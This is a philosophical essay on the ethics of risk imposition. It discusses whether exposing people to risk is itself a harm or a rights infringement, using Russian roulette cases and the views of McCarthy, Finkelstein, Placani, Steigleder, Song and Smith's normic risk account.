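Rowe uses a case he calls Deadly Bingo to answer those who might avoid this problem by appealing to a risk that exists independently of anyone's beliefs. Beth has a machine that tumbles twenty lottery balls and fires a gun at Adam if it draws number 13. If the risk itself harms Adam, it must do so while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk before Beth turns the machine on and nothing is left to chance once the ball comes out. But suppose a perfect predictor can tell that number 13 will not come up. Someone who was looking after Adam's interests and knew of this prediction would pay nothing to have the machine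 stopped. Rowe thinks this person would be willing to pay something if the risk itself were harming Adam.

Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the objective risk is the confidence an ideal reasoner would have if he knew as much as possible about the relevant facts. This risk, like the temperature, is determined by facts about the world, and either can make it unsafe for someone to go for a run. If a perfect prediction is possible in Deadly Bingo, the objective risk was zero, so the example doesn't show that a real risk is harmless. If it isn't possible, the person looking after Adam may have good reason to pay.

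This is a good answer to Rowe, but in the roulette case it has the same problem as Thomson's measure of risk. An ideal reasoner would know where the bullet was as soon as the cylinder stopped, so a player who picked up a revolver that someone else had already spun would not harm the sleeper.

### The preference not to be at risk

Claire Finkelstein, a legal philosopher, argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people prefer not to face a chance of harm, and that frustrating this preference makes them worse off. Because her account does not depend on options, it covers the patient with the sponge, who has no safer option but would rather not have it inside him. It also seems to cover the sleeper, who would have told the player to leave if asked.

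Perry objects that people can prefer almost anything, including being in danger. Oberdiek adds that people often prefer what is bad for them because they don't know the facts. But if we count only the preferences of someone who knows all the facts, the risk disappears, because she would know whether the gun was going to fire.

Bowen thinks Finkelstein's view survives both objections. Defenders of the view can accept that a risk does not harm someone who really doesn't mind it. And people can be well informed without knowing the future. Suppose a man wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know he has developed a cherry allergy, which causes a reaction half the time. He could learn about the allergy and the odds without learning whether this slice will make him ill.

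Bowen himself objects that we want most things of this kind only for the sake of something else. Dan hopes for snow in the mountains so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he doesn't go. The snow does not make his life any better, because he wanted it only for the skiing. The sleeper's wish not to be at risk seems similar. She wants to avoid the risk because she doesn't want to be shot, and nobody shot her.

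To test this, Bowen imagines someone who would be compensated so well for an injury that she doesn't care whether it happens. It would be odd for her still to object to the *risk* of the injury, apart from any anxiety it causes her. Finkelstein's account might apply to the few people, if there are any, who want to avoid risk for its own sake. But then it would be worse to play Russian roulette on them than on people who simply want to stay alive, which seems absurd.

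Zhou (2024) has since defended the desire-based account in *Undesirably risky affairs*, and considers the strongest objection to it to be that there is no such thing as harm by risk.

### The insult of being a target

Placani thinks that Oberdiek's account misses what victims of an attempted murder would complain about. They would complain that someone had dared to try to kill them, not that they had lost the option of moving to the left. She argues that people have an interest in dignity, which others set back when they treat them as targets. This is true even of someone in a coma. Placani calls this setback a "seed-harm", which may or may not grow into the injury that the attacker intends.

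Placani can also use her account to answer Perry, who holds that only setbacks to core interests, such as life and health, are harms, and that the interest in not being put at risk merely derives from these. She points out that Perry assumes risk sets back no core interest, even though he lists dignity as one.

However, the account may not apply to the roulette player. Placani limits her argument to people who impose a risk because they want the harm to happen. She contrasts them with Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. A man who plays roulette for the thrill may be like Martin, since he wants danger but doesn't necessarily want the sleeper to die. Placani allows that reckless and negligent people can also set back someone's dignity but does not try to say when. It is easy to believe this of the roulette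 player, who treats the sleeper's life as a plaything, but harder to believe it of a driver who looks away from the road for a moment.

Rowe raises a different problem, that the insult does not depend on the risk. Beth shows the same contempt for Adam whether her revolver contains a bullet or a blank. If her contempt harms him, it does so even when he is in no danger, so the harm can't come from the risk.

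Bowen argues that putting people at risk is disrespectful because we owe it to them not to do so, and that Placani therefore can't use the disrespect to explain why we owe it to them. This objection seems too hasty for cases where someone is targeted, since wanting to kill someone is disrespectful whether or not there is a separate duty about risk. It is stronger against any attempt to extend Placani's account to carelessness, because a careless driver shows disrespect for a pedestrian only if he ought to have been more careful for the pedestrian's sake.

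### Adding the risk to the injury

Bowen has another argument, which applies however one explains why risk is a harm. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50 per cent chance of electrocution and another to a 25 per cent chance, and both receive the same shock. If risk is itself a harm, the first person suffered more harm in total. But they seem to have been equally harmed.

Finkelstein and Placani reply that when the injury happens, it absorbs the harm of the risk. In Placani's comparison, a plant includes the seed it grew from, and we don't count the seed separately. Bowen uses some simple numbers to show what follows. Let the shock be a harm of 100 units, and let each risk be a harm of 100 times its probability:

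| | Chance of shock | Harm if no shock occurs | Total if shock occurs, added | Total if shock occurs, absorbed | Extra harm from the shock, if absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.5 | 50 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Second person | 0.25 | 25 | 125 | 100 | 75 |

If the harm from the risk counts as part of the harm from the shock, both people suffer 100 units in total, as they should. But then the same shock makes the first person only 50 units worse off and the second 75.

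A defender of absorption could say that this happens with other losses too, since wrecking a dented car destroys less value than wrecking a new one. But this comparison works only if the risk does lasting damage, as the dent does. The sleeper wakes up as well as before, so it is hard to see what damage a shot would have absorbed.

### When the sleeper finds out

Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, rejects Oberdiek and Finkelstein's view that being at risk is itself a way of being worse off. Maheshwari accepts that risk *causes* harm, such as distress, but thinks this explanation of why imposing a risk is wrong applies only in a narrow range of cases.

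Suppose the player tells the sleeper the next morning what he did. She may become afraid, buy a lock or move out, and Bowen agrees that the player may have harmed her in these ways. But if this harm were her only complaint, he could avoid wronging her by keeping quiet. A man who falsely claimed to have played roulette on her would cause the same fear without putting her at any risk. Her distress gives her a further complaint, but she seems to be distressed about a wrong he had already done.

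### A right without a harm

If the critics are right, the player did not harm the sleeper, but he may still have infringed a right of hers, just as a harmless trespass infringes a landowner's right. Perry himself holds that imposing a risk may be wrong even though it is not a harm. The critics' argument defeats only the attempt to base a right against risk on a loss that everyone exposed to risk suffers.

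Bowen suggests basing the right on how easily the victim could have suffered a loss. He borrows an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who compares a ball at the bottom of a hole with a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither has fallen, but a slight breeze would bring down the second. The sleeper was like the second ball, because she would have died if the cylinder had stopped in a slightly different place. Bowen proposes that, besides a right not to be harmed, people have a right that others not act in ways that could easily have harmed them. This right still protects the sleeper's well-being, but the player can infringe it without making her worse off. It also protects babies and people in comas.

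It is harder to say how strong such a right would be. Many philosophers agree with Thomson that the strength of a right depends on how much harm its holder would suffer if someone infringed it, which is why the right against torture is stronger than the right against a slap. By this measure, a right whose infringement does no harm would have no strength. But the sleeper's right seems strong, and it would have to be strong to justify using serious force against the player.

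We could instead multiply the harm by its probability. The sleeper's right would then be one-sixth as strong as her right not to be killed, so it would still be very strong. But in Smith's version of the game it would be 100,000 times weaker than that, and trivial reasons might override it. If we ignore the probability and consider only how bad the harm would have been, a right against any risk of death would be as strong as the right not to be killed. That can't be correct either, since someone forced to choose between killing one person and playing a single round of roulette on another should choose the roulette.

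A research project at Stockholm University proposes that the strength of the right should depend partly on the right-holder's attitude to risk, because this indicates how much she values what the right protects. A cautious person would then have a stronger right than a daring one. This makes some sense when people are deciding which risks to accept for themselves. But if the sleeper were a keen rock climber, her housemate would have no more excuse to play roulette on her, since she chose only the dangers of climbing.

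## McCarthy's argument that every risk infringes a right

David McCarthy holds that people have a right against every risk of harm that others impose on them, and that we constantly infringe this right, usually without doing anything wrong. He therefore rejects what philosophers call the paralysis objection. Anyone who drives to work slightly endangers pedestrians, and anyone who cooks slightly endangers the neighbours. The objection is that if pedestrians and neighbours have a right against every such risk, and people may never infringe a right, then nobody may drive or cook.

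### Banning risky acts or paying for them

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains an early version of the objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, Nozick believed that people's rights come before any government and limit what governments may do. Thomson relied on the law to settle whether the risk from the log in the road was wrong, but Nozick couldn't do the same, because he first had to know which risks infringe rights.

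*Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University research project description, traces Nozick's difficulty to his assumptions that rights are absolute, or nearly so, and that a right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm itself. Together these imply that imposing a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone is as hard to justify as killing them.

Nozick considered banning risky acts, or allowing them as long as people paid for any damage. A complete ban would prevent people from doing almost anything. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* gives the example of a little pollution that drifts to the ground and slightly raises someone's chance of a mild skin irritation. If people have a powerful right against even this, nobody may light a fire without the consent of everyone the smoke might affect.

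Allowing risky acts and requiring compensation is more practical, but it makes rights seem like things anyone may infringe for a price. Nozick worried that people would live in fear if they knew that anyone could break their arm for a fee, including people whose arms were never broken and who therefore received nothing. He also thought that full compensation could be unfair. If a man takes your car and pays just enough to leave you no worse off, he keeps the whole benefit of the exchange. If he had needed your agreement, you could have bargained for a share.

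### The harm multiplied by its probability

McCarthy denies that rights are absolute. Like Thomson, he weighs the good an infringement does against the burden on the right-holder, so he needs a way to measure the burden a risk imposes.

He uses the standard method of multiplying the harm by its probability. Suppose we can measure harms in units. Then:

0.1 × 10 = 0.01 × 100 = 1 × 1

A 0.1 chance of a ten-unit harm, a 0.01 chance of a hundred-unit harm, and a one-unit harm that is certain are equal burdens.

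By this measure, the roulette player imposed a burden on the sleeper equal to one-sixth of the burden of death. McCarthy means that she was "prospectively" worse off, because her prospects were worse when the player pulled the trigger, not that she suffered that much harm. Unlike Oberdiek, he doesn't have to identify something that she lost.

McCarthy describes what he calls a sliding scale, on which the greater the burden a risk imposes, the more good is needed to justify it. Ordinary driving imposes such a small burden that convenience or pleasure can justify it. Speeding usually can't be justified, but it may be permissible if the driver is taking a badly injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation imposes such a great burden that no amount of good would normally justify it, except in self-defence and similar cases.

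McCarthy also suggests that an infringement may be permissible only if at least one person gains more from it than the right-holder loses. Under this condition, a large audience's combined enjoyment could not justify a round of Russian roulette, because no single spectator's enjoyment outweighs a one-in-six chance of death. If the chance of death were tiny, one spectator's enjoyment might outweigh it, and McCarthy then has to appeal to the player's intentions.

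McCarthy admits that he relies on intuition to decide how much good is enough to justify a given risk. But he aims only to show that rights can explain why larger risks need better reasons, and he can do that without exact figures on the sliding scale.

His use of multiplication is easier to dispute. Many people would rather accept a certain one-unit harm than a 0.01 chance of a hundred-unit harm. Stockholm University's project description objects that McCarthy's formula ignores this aversion to risk, although rights are supposed to protect the interests of the people who hold them. McCarthy could reply that an injury people dread so much should be counted as a larger harm. That would account for some of their caution, but not for an aversion to risk itself.

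### Consent, force and punishment

McCarthy thinks the Risk Thesis also explains many of our other beliefs about risk. Researchers need a volunteer's consent to expose her to radiation because the benefits of an ordinary experiment are not great enough to override her right. Drivers don't need consent from pedestrians, who have the same right, because the benefits of driving are great enough to override it and asking everyone would be too burdensome.

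The thesis also helps to explain when people may use force. According to McCarthy, they may use proportionate force to stop someone from *impermissibly* infringing a right. The sleeper may fight off the roulette player, but she may not attack a neighbour who is lighting a gas stove. On McCarthy's view, the player is about to infringe her right against risk even if the next chamber is empty. Thomson could say that the sleeper would be defending her claim not to be shot, but the player is not about to infringe that claim if the chamber is empty.

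McCarthy gives a similar explanation of why the state may punish people for imposing risks. This leaves a puzzle about luck, because courts punish a murderer more severely than someone who tried equally hard to kill and failed. Following the philosopher David Lewis, McCarthy suggests that we can treat such people equally by giving them the same *expected* punishment. Suppose the sentence is 20 years for a successful poisoning and two years for a failed one. Two poisoners who each have a 50 per cent chance of success face the same expected sentence of 11 years, even if only one victim dies. A poisoner with a 10 per cent chance of success faces an expected sentence of 3.8 years.

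This treats the first two poisoners equally before anyone knows the result, but it is less clearly fair to them afterwards, when one is serving ten times as long as the other for doing the same thing.

### Two ways to pay for a risk

Compensation is a harder problem for McCarthy. Thomson doubted the Risk Thesis partly because people do not seem to owe anything for risks that come to nothing. McCarthy's reasoning makes the problem worse, since he thinks a risk is morally equivalent to the certainty of a smaller harm. If people must compensate others for harms that are certain, it seems that they must also compensate them for risks, yet drivers do not compensate pedestrians they endanger but do not hit.

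McCarthy answers that there is more than one way to compensate someone for a risk. Suppose a man exposes a woman to a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, and she is neither averse to financial risk nor attracted to it. Under the Direct Payment Rule, he pays her $10 whether or not she loses the money. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, he pays her $100 if she loses it and nothing otherwise.

McCarthy argues that the second rule compensates her even when nothing goes wrong, because the guarantee of payment is itself the compensation. If she loses the $100, she gets it back, and if she doesn't, she has no loss to make up for. Either way, she is no worse off than if he had never put her at risk. The guarantee works like an insurance policy, which is worth having even in a year when the holder makes no claim.

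Both rules cost the same on average. If ten people each face this risk, the Direct Payment Rule requires ten payments of $10, while the Natural Lottery Rule requires about one payment of $100. But the Natural Lottery Rule is much easier to follow. For a one-in-ten-thousand risk, the Direct Payment Rule would require ten thousand times as many payments in the long run. People would also have to find out who had been at risk and how great each risk was. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, they only need to know who suffered harm and who caused it. Nobody has to work out the probability, which McCarthy calls a "truly delightful feature" of this rule.

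McCarthy thinks the easier rule is better for everyone, because people who impose risks spend less on administration and people who bear them are more likely to get what they are owed. He concludes that the Natural Lottery Rule applies to most risks. The rule is also close to existing practice, in which people usually pay only if they have harmed someone. In *Liability and Risk* (1996), McCarthy had argued that risk is central to deciding when people are liable and for how much.

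McCarthy also suggests adjusting the rule to deal with part of Nozick's worry about fear. People who know they are at risk could be guaranteed more than the cost of the injury if they are injured. The chance of receiving the extra money would make up for the fear, even for those who were never injured.

### One right instead of two

McCarthy accepts something very like the Harm Thesis, but he concludes that people have no right not to be harmed separate from their right against risk. He worries that victims would otherwise be compensated twice. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg has both imposed a risk on her and harmed her. If these infringed two different rights, and each infringement called for compensation, the driver would have to pay twice for the same broken leg.

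McCarthy's solution is to keep only the right against risk. He points out that this would not permit anyone to harm people knowingly, because someone who knowingly breaks a person's leg imposes a risk of a broken leg with a probability of one. McCarthy therefore treats the right against harm as part of the right against risk, which reverses Thomson's position.

The worry about double payment isn't a good reason to give up the Harm Thesis. If a thief takes my vase and then smashes it, he infringes both my right that he not take it and my right that he not break it, but he owes me the price of only one vase. A single payment can satisfy two duties if both are duties to compensate for the same loss.

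McCarthy's view that what people may do depends on the expected results of their acts, not the actual results, gives him a better reason. But if the expected results depend on the evidence, the host who unknowingly put poisoned sugar in his guest's tea imposed no risk, so on McCarthy's view he infringed no right of hers even if she died. People persuaded by Thomson's examples of harm without fault will want to keep a separate right not to be harmed.

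### Rights that give way to toast

McCarthy avoids forbidding almost every action by allowing people to infringe the right against risk for very ordinary reasons. Suppose making toast carries a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a neighbour, and a death is 100 million times as bad as a slice of toast is good. The burden on the neighbour is then one-tenth as great as the pleasure of the toast, so McCarthy can say that the pleasure justifies the risk.

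Smith accepts that people may make toast but finds this explanation "jarring". He doubts that wanting toast could justify infringing rights when untoasted bread is available. One can agree without thinking that rights are absolute, since saving a life may be a good enough reason to take another person's drug, but a small pleasure is the wrong kind of reason. Smith calls this the "cheapening of rights" problem and refers to Song's *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions* (2019), which argues that only some risks infringe rights.

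McCarthy suspects that we dislike the idea of trivial infringements only because we still half believe that rights are absolute. He also thinks we don't take small risks to many people seriously enough, and that accepting the Risk Thesis might correct this. If talk of so many rights did make people respect them less, philosophers could still use the thesis to explain what is permissible without using it in public debate.

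The last of these replies is about public opinion, so it doesn't answer Smith's objection that McCarthy's right has too little effect to be a right. The person making toast doesn't have to ask his neighbour or have a serious reason. In practice, the right requires him only to pay if there is a fire, and the Harm Thesis can explain that duty just as well.

The right McCarthy proposes matters more when the risks are larger, as with radiation or roulette. He can say that the toaster case is at the bottom of the same scale, and that it would be arbitrary to set a higher minimum for infringing the right. Smith's objection gives us a reason to look for such a minimum, but it doesn't show where it is.

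### When the payment fails

The Natural Lottery Rule compensates people fully only if they can be sure of getting the money. Suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that the man in the earlier example could pay the $100. The woman's guarantee is then worth $5, although the risk he imposed on her is equivalent to a loss of $10. McCarthy says nobody can be certain under either rule that people will pay what they owe. But direct payments at least come early, when the person imposing the risk may still have the money.

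A more serious problem is that some injuries cannot be compensated. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* argues that the law of torts, which requires people to repair the losses they wrongfully cause, cannot deal with such injuries, and that direct regulation of risk is needed instead. In the roulette case, a promise to compensate the sleeper if she is killed would be worthless to her, and although her family might receive something, the right against risk was supposed to be hers.

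By McCarthy's own standard, then, the Natural Lottery Rule does not compensate the sleeper for the risk. If infringing her right calls for full compensation, the player should owe her a direct payment even though the gun did not fire. That conclusion is not absurd, but McCarthy cannot then use the rule to explain away the appearance that the player owes her nothing, and this is the example for which he most needs the rule.

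McCarthy does allow direct payments in some cases. In one, hospital scientists accidentally expose a visitor, Jones, to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of developing an incurable cancer. No payment could make up for the cancer if she gets it. But before the accident she might have agreed to run such a small risk for a reasonable sum, so it makes sense to pay her that sum now.

Some critics think requiring compensation brings back the paralysis problem. If people may impose risks only when they can compensate the people exposed to them, a driver must be able to pay for any injury he might cause, which could cost more than he will ever earn. The same is true of anyone who lights a stove in a block of flats. Paying people directly for bearing a risk would be no easier, since the driver would have to pay every pedestrian he passed. These critics conclude that a right against risk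 needs a threshold below which risks do not infringe it.

McCarthy can reply that driving is permissible because its benefits outweigh the burden, and that the duty to compensate is a separate matter. This reply avoids paralysis, but it leaves many people infringing the rights of others every day with no prospect of paying for the harm they might do. Compulsory insurance makes this less of a problem for driving, but people don't insure themselves against every risk they impose.

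One could instead deny that infringing a right always creates a duty to compensate. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* does so, partly because of cases in which someone blamelessly infringes another person's claim. If that is correct, the fact that people don't pay those they put at risk is no evidence against a right against risk. But McCarthy could then no longer argue that the Risk Thesis is true because it explains why people must compensate those they injure.

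### Liability for risk in negligence law

Legal philosophers have also resisted McCarthy's theory, because courts normally award damages for negligence only when a careless act has caused harm. Handfield and Pisciotta defend the theory in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* and argue that it could help improve the law. In the 1948 American case Summers v. Tice, two hunters carelessly shot toward the same man, but only one hit him. A victim in this position may be unable to prove which hunter injured him. If he needs that proof to recover damages, the hunter who hit him can avoid paying because the other hunter was equally careless.

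A similar problem arises when a company carelessly exposes people to a chemical that raises their chance of cancer from 10 to 15 per cent. About a third of the cancers in the group will be due to the chemical, but no patient can show that hers is one of them. McCarthy's theory allows for a rule under which the company pays each patient a third of her loss, matching its share of the risk.

Ripstein objects that theories of this kind cannot explain why only careless people are liable, or why the amount they owe depends on the victim's actual loss. Handfield and Pisciotta reply that the Natural Lottery Rule explains the amount, because a promise to pay for the actual loss is a way of compensating someone for the risk. To explain why only careless people are liable, they suggest that we could count people as imposing a risk only when they fail to take reasonable care.

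This suggestion makes the theory fit the law better, but it gives up the Risk Thesis as McCarthy stated it. A careful driver still has some chance of killing a pedestrian. If we say he imposes no risk, we no longer claim that people have a right against *every* risk. Handfield and Pisciotta admit the idea is something of a legal fiction. They also leave aside Ripstein's broader complaint that the theory makes liability for negligence depend on a different principle from liability in the rest of the law.

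Another possible objection starts from Perry's view that risk is not a form of harm. If negligence law should compensate people only for harm, it should not compensate them for risk. Perry does not draw this conclusion, and Handfield and Pisciotta reject the assumption that only harm calls for compensation. They need to show only that imposing a risk can be a *wrong*. They think the roulette player wronged his victim even if the bullet's position meant the gun could not fire, because we should judge him by what a reasonable person could have known. This answers the objection well, but it won't persuade those who think that rights depend on the facts.

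### Steigleder's two kinds of risk

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, also bases the ethics of risk on rights but doesn't accept that every risk infringes one. He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason. They also have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. If we considered only the people at risk, we would give their rights priority over everyone else's right to act freely.

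McCarthy therefore distinguishes F-risks (for "freedom"), which people are generally free to impose, from W-risks (for "well-being"), which they may impose only for special reasons.

Some F-risks are permissible because they are unlikely to lead to harm if people take care, and any harm would be minor or easy to repair. A woman may drink coffee while reading a borrowed book if she can afford to replace it. But she should put the coffee away if the book is a first edition with a personal dedication to the owner's grandfather. Other F-risks could kill someone but are permissible because people can control them. Steigleder's examples are careful driving and using a well-maintained gas stove.

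All other risks are W-risks, including any that could cause a catastrophe. People may impose W-risks if those affected give free and informed consent, or sometimes to protect more important rights. W-risks may also be permissible when they are unavoidable in a practice that protects everyone from greater dangers. For example, criminal courts will sometimes convict innocent people, but everyone would be less safe without the courts. Steigleder adds that society must help those harmed by such practices, since everyone else benefits from them.

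This avoids cheapening rights, because a man who makes toast with a toaster in good condition infringes no right. The Russian roulette player does infringe one, because he can't control where the cylinder stops and none of the special reasons applies to him. Steigleder also doesn't count an activity among the F-risks if danger is part of its purpose.

Driving is a harder case for Steigleder. Even a careful driver can have a heart attack at the wheel, and in a country with millions of careful drivers, some pedestrians will die this way. McCarthy can say that such a driver infringed the victim's right and so owes compensation. On Steigleder's view, the driver was exercising his own right, so it is harder to explain why he should have to pay. Steigleder also has to say how much control over a car is enough, since nobody has complete control.

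## Where a right against high risk could draw its line

The High-Risk Thesis, in its usual form, is that people have a right that others not impose on them more than a certain probability of harm. If the threshold is one in 500,000, a figure Smith uses for illustration, ordinary Russian roulette infringes a right, but making toast, with perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a neighbour, does not. A threshold also avoids Smith's objection that McCarthy's theory trivialises rights, because we can hold that nobody may infringe this right without a weighty reason.

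Song defends a version of this view, the Sophisticated High-risk Thesis, and argues that it is better than McCarthy's. On Song's account, low risks infringe nobody's rights. High risks do, but any of three principles can justify imposing them. A principle of consent could cover a surgeon whose patient agrees to a dangerous operation, and a principle of preventing disaster could cover firefighters who blow up a building to stop a fire from reaching a town. A principle of reciprocity could cover mountaineers who endanger one another by roping themselves together. None of these principles justifies what the roulette player does, however many people enjoy watching him. Steigleder allows some similar exceptions, but he sorts risks mainly by whether people can control them, while Song sorts them by size.

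Defenders of a right against high risk must say how high a risk has to be to violate it, and Thomson doubted that "high" has a clear enough boundary. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith discusses a risk-management method that sets the threshold by the risks people already face in daily life. These risks vary from place to place, so people who live beside a dangerous road would have less protection against further dangers than people in a quiet village, which seems unfair. A rough boundary might be good enough if the only difficulty were where to put it, but two cases suggest that no probability would work.

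### A gun from a large pile

The first is Smith's game with 100,000 six-chamber revolvers and a single bullet. The chance of death is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, so the player infringes no right. If we lowered the threshold to one in a million, he could use more revolvers. With 200 million, the chance of death would be one in 1.2 billion, which is lower than the risk from making toast.

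Song's principles don't help here because they apply only to high risks. Yet the game has the same signs of an infringement as ordinary roulette. Smith is inclined to think even extreme force would be permissible to stop it. That is doubtful, since killing the player to prevent a one-in-600,000 chance of death seems disproportionate. But a bystander could surely knock the gun out of his hand, whereas nobody may knock away a neighbour's toaster to prevent the risk it poses.

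Nozick suggested that risky activities such as mining and running trains differ from this kind of game because they are valuable to society or are a normal and important part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster. And a deadly game of chance would still be wrong if a society treated it as an important custom, as the villagers do in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*.

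### Whether the intention makes the difference

McCarthy faces a similar problem, although he doesn't use a threshold. On his view, playing low-risk roulette and making toast both infringe rights, so he must explain why only making toast is permissible. Following Thomson, he answers that the roulette player intends to impose a risk of death, while the person making toast merely foresees one.

Smith answers with the case of a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers to make him a slice of toast if he will play low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He accepts, although he does not want to endanger anyone and may even regret the risk. His behaviour is hardly better than if he had played for the thrill.

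One might reply that the man still intends the risk, because he uses it as a means of getting toast. Smith thinks he clearly uses the *game* as a means, but it is less clear that he uses the risk. This may depend on why the other person gives him the toast. If she wants the neighbour to be in danger, the danger seems to be part of the man's means. But suppose she only wants to find out whether the trigger works, and the man points the gun at the neighbour because he can't be bothered to turn around. The danger then doesn't help him get toast, but what he does is still clearly wrong.

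Smith also reverses the example. A man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster solely to expose his neighbour to the tiny risk of a fire. His motive is nasty, but the neighbour may not break his fingers or smash the toaster to stop him, and it would be cruel to punish him. Smith thinks the act may even be permissible. Someone who disagrees could still accept that it is very different from playing Russian roulette on someone.

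The philosopher Sune Holm proposes looking at the player's reasons for acting, which include the fact that the game will endanger someone. Smith thinks the same examples count against this proposal, since the man who plays for toast doesn't play because the game will endanger someone. Intentions may somewhat affect how bad an act is, but they don't seem to explain the large difference between these two cases.

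### The pond and the river

The other difficult case comes from McCarthy, who adapted it from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical in secret. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with his neighbour, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure to a harmful amount. If he dumps it in the river, each of the million people living downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one person will be harmed is:

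1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

If the man uses the river, there is therefore about a 63 per cent chance of at least one victim (Smith gives 64 per cent). The expected number of victims is one, compared with one-thousandth if he uses the pond.

If the threshold lies between one in a thousand and one in a million, he infringes his neighbour's right by using the pond but nobody's right by using the river. Other things being equal, he should then choose the river, which seems wrong. Using the river is a case of distributed risk, where the risk that someone will be harmed is high but the risk to each person is low. According to the project description from Stockholm University, McKerlie thought that theories of rights encourage people to spread risks thinly. Giving the right to the whole group would prevent this but would conflict with the idea that rights belong to individuals.

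The chance of 63 per cent depends on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that the chemical has a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning everyone downstream and will otherwise harm nobody. Each person faces the same risk as before, and the average number of victims is still one. But the chance that anyone will be harmed is one in a million, much lower than if the man had used the pond. A threshold for each person's risk doesn't distinguish this tiny chance of mass death from the earlier case, in which at least one death was probable.

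McCarthy's own view gives a better answer about the original river, because it holds that every risk infringes a right. The man infringes a million rights by using the river and only one by using the pond. Each of the million people downstream bears a thousandth of the burden the neighbour would have borne, so the total burden is a thousand times greater.

### Risk as a need for explanation

Smith keeps the threshold but applies it to a different kind of risk, normic risk, which he and two colleagues developed in *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020). On this view, the risk that an act will cause harm depends on how much special explanation the harm would need, given the act.

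If the roulette player shot the sleeper, nobody would wonder how it could have happened. The bullet had to be in some chamber, and it was as normal for it to be in that one as in any other, however many revolvers there were. But if a neighbour died because someone made toast, we would want to know what had gone wrong. The wiring might have been faulty or something flammable might have been nearby, and the person making toast must have failed to put the fire out or raise the alarm.

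An event can be "normal" in this sense even if it is rare. A particular set of lottery numbers hardly ever wins, but if it does, its win needs no more explanation than any other set's would.

Smith makes this more precise by ranking possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The most normal worlds have a rank of zero, the next most normal have a rank of one, and so on. A harm's abnormality, given an act, is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act causes the harm minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which someone performs the act. A lower result means a higher normic risk.

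In the roulette case, both ranks are zero, so the abnormality of the sleeper's death is zero. Adding revolvers can't change this. The bullet must be somewhere, so at least one of its possible positions has a rank of zero. If all the positions are equally normal, they all have a rank of zero. In the toast case, if a fatal fire happens only in worlds of rank three or above, the abnormality of the neighbour's death is three.

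Under Smith's Normic High-Risk Thesis, a person has a right that others not act in ways that bring the abnormality of her being harmed below a certain threshold. If the threshold is two, the roulette player infringes a right, even with 200 million revolvers, but the person making toast does not. No probability threshold could give both results.

Smith accepts that probability is one way to measure risk. Measured that way, he grants, doubling the number of revolvers halves the risk and may make the game less bad. But he thinks the right depends on a different sense of risk, in which the game always carries a higher risk than making toast.

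This sense of risk extends beyond guns. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard compares two bombs that are equally unlikely to go off. One will explode if a particular lottery ticket wins. The other will explode only if three bizarre events occur, including the monarch deciding to speak a sentence of Polish in a public speech. Many people find the first bomb riskier. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, point out that this judgement persists when people know that the probabilities are equal, which suggests that it isn't a mistake in reasoning.

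Normic risk also helps with a case that caused trouble for Thomson, in which a player picks up a revolver that someone else has already spun. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* says that we should always judge abnormality by a body of evidence. The player's evidence doesn't tell him where the bullet is, so the sleeper's death would need no special explanation, even if the next chamber is empty.

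### Why a group's risk always falls on someone

Smith's measure also makes distributed risk impossible. If there is a high normic risk that somebody downstream will be harmed, then somebody is harmed in some fairly normal world. The victim in that world is a particular person, say Dana, so Dana is at high normic risk.

Smith's general rule is that "A or B happens" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. If harm to Dana has an abnormality of four and harm to Eve has an abnormality of seven, then harm to at least one of them has an abnormality of four. By contrast, many small probabilities can add up to a large one.

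How this applies to the river depends on details that McCarthy left out. Suppose people downstream normally use the water, the amount of the chemical that reaches them varies, and amounts at the top of the normal range make them ill. An illness would then need no special explanation, so everyone downstream would be at high normic risk. The man would therefore infringe a million rights by using the river but only one by using the pond, which makes using the river worse.

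Smith also considers a river that runs through private land behind a high fence. If someone downstream were poisoned, we would have to explain how she got past the fence and why she was willing to trespass, so the normic risk to everyone is now low. But the chance that someone will be harmed could still be 63 per cent if the chemical is more toxic or there are more people downstream. Smith accepts that it may then be better for the man to dump the chemical in the river than in the pond, partly because a trespasser would share responsibility for her injury.

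This is hard to believe. If the man knows that someone will probably get over the fence and be poisoned, it seems no defence that any particular person who did so would have behaved oddly. Smith could set a higher threshold for abnormality, so that people would have a right even against quite abnormal harms, but many everyday activities would then also infringe rights. He suggests that anyone who thinks the river is always worse should look for an explanation outside individual rights.

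### Likely harms that would be abnormal

The same problem can arise when only one person is at risk. Smith imagines an earthquake-damaged building whose roof will collapse if any of its 20 supports fails. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so its failure would need a special explanation. By the rule for "or", a collapse would be just as abnormal as the failure of the weakest support. But if each support has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and these chances are independent, the chance of a collapse is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

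Smith raises this problem for his theory of rational choice, in which people may ignore harms that are abnormal enough, and he does not resolve it. It is also a problem for his theory of rights. A landlord who moved an unsuspecting tenant into the building would impose a low normic risk on her, even though the roof would probably fall on her.

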